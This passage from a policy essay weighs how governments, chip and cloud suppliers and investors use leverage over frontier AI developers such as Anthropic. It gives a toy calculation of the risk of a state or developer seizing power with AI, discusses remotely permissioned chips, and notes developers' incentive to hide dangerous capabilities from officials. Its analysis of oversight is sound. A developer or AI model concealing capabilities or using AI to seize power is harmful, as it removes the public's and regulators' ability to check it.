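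If Amazon, Google and Microsoft want Anthropic to accept the same safety test, their safest course is therefore to lobby together for a law. Failing that, each could decide separately to require a test that an independent body has written.

### Whose purposes leverage serves

The strongest objection to all of this is that whoever holds leverage can use it for their own ends, and they may not want safer AI. The Pentagon used its leverage over Anthropic to demand fewer safeguards. Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that, before the dispute became a formal ban, a senior defence official told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

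Soon after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon and said it had secured all the limits Anthropic wanted and more. Duffy notes that OpenAI can enforce those limits only by ending the contract, which Anthropic had thought it was free to do. Developers that resist an improper demand can therefore undercut each other, just as suppliers do.

A government may also want political loyalty. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a July 2025 executive order, US federal agencies may buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". Officials decide what counts as neutral, so they could use this requirement to favor their own politics.

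Private holders of leverage have their own aims. Investors may want a developer to move faster, and a supplier that also sells AI may want to weaken a competitor. Musk could profit from deciding that Anthropic had broken his "harm humanity" condition. Amazon, which reportedly relayed the warning that led to the June export order, sells its own models, but its large stake in Anthropic gave it a reason not to harm the company.

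The greatest danger is a state that takes over the leading developer. A company with very capable AI has no army, police or power to tax, but a state that owned the company would have all of these as well as the AI. Suppose a country's leaders and the head of its top developer each have a 5 percent chance of trying to seize power with AI, and each side has an 80 percent chance of stopping the other. The chance of a successful seizure is then 1 percent for each, or about 2 percent in total. After a takeover, only the leaders could try, but the developer could no longer refuse to help them, so the total could rise to 5 percent.

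The comparison changes if the developer becomes too strong to control. If the state had only a 10 percent chance of stopping it, the danger from the developer would be 4.5 percent and the total danger 5.5 percent, slightly more than after a takeover. These numbers are invented, and courts or soldiers might still stop a country's leaders. But the example suggests that a takeover is hard to justify while the state can still restrain the developer by other means.

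Executives have interests too, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present race between a few unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The objection is therefore a better argument for spreading leverage among several holders and choosing demands that are hard to abuse than for leaving developers alone. For example, requiring testing by an independent evaluator gives a government little control over the developer, while a veto over what the model says gives it a lot.

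The same reasoning applies to chips that need regular permission to run. If a government held the only key for signing that permission, it could shut down a developer for criticizing it. If any one of three independent bodies could renew the permission, the chips would stop only if all three refused. But one lenient body could then keep a dangerous developer running.

### Whether pressure drives developers away

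Heavy or early pressure may also destroy the leverage it relies on. In the earlier invented example, a second supplier cut the value of the cloud company's threat from $3.3bn to $0.1bn. If a demand for a modest safety test frightened the developer into signing with that supplier, the cloud company could lose $3.2bn of future leverage. Duffy notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, though American export controls may not be the reason.

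But developers also look for new suppliers to save money and grow. Anthropic built software for several kinds of chip long before anyone threatened to cut it off, so a supplier that waits may lose its leverage anyway. The supplier would do better to ask early and without a threat, ideally while negotiating a new contract, and to offer something in return, such as a lower price.

Moving abroad is a less serious risk for now, because a developer would need years to rebuild its data centres elsewhere, but hiding capability is easier. If a developer expects officials to suspend any model it reports as dangerous, it has a reason to keep such models secret or avoid testing them thoroughly. Officials can reduce this risk by punishing a developer much more severely for a danger it conceals than for one it reports, and by protecting employees who come forward. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government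 about the encryption flaws without being threatened, which suggests that developers will share some alarming discoveries if they expect help with them.

### A checklist for judging a use of leverage

Six questions help to distinguish a legitimate use of leverage from an abuse. The table applies them to three cases.

| Question | Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | June export order | OpenAI's restructuring |
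|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a lawful basis? | For the exclusion from Pentagon systems, so far; not for the boycott | Untested | Yes, charity law |
| Are the reasons public? | Yes, but mixed with political complaints | Partly | Yes |
| Would rivals get the same treatment? | Doubtful, given OpenAI's deal | Unclear | Only OpenAI needed consent |
| Is it proportionate? | The boycott was not | Two models, with a partial release after two weeks | Mostly |
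| Can a court or independent body review it? | Yes, but only afterwards | Not before it ended | Yes |
| Does it have an end date? | No clear one | Not at the start, but it lasted 18 days | The states used their consent once |

One test of proportionality is whether a milder measure would have worked. Section 3252, one of the laws the Pentagon used, allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it do that.

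When a supplier sells its own AI, the best test of its safety demands is whether it applies them equally to its own models. If Google required outside testing of Anthropic's models but not of DeepMind's, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that safety was an excuse. An investor with shares in several developers should ask the same of all of them, but decide its terms independently of other investors.

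Investors and compute suppliers rarely have to justify their actions to a judge beforehand, so their contracts should name an independent evaluator and provide for a quick appeal. A government may have to issue an emergency order before any review, but a court should be able to examine the order within days. Duffy wants Congress to state that officials may not use laws aimed at foreign adversaries to punish American companies. Such a rule would also make the court's review easier.

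The end date should apply to the holder's emergency power, but not necessarily to the developer's promises. For example, a government's right to suspend a model might lapse after 30 days unless a court renews it, but a developer's promise not to build secret loyalties into its models should last as long as it trains models.
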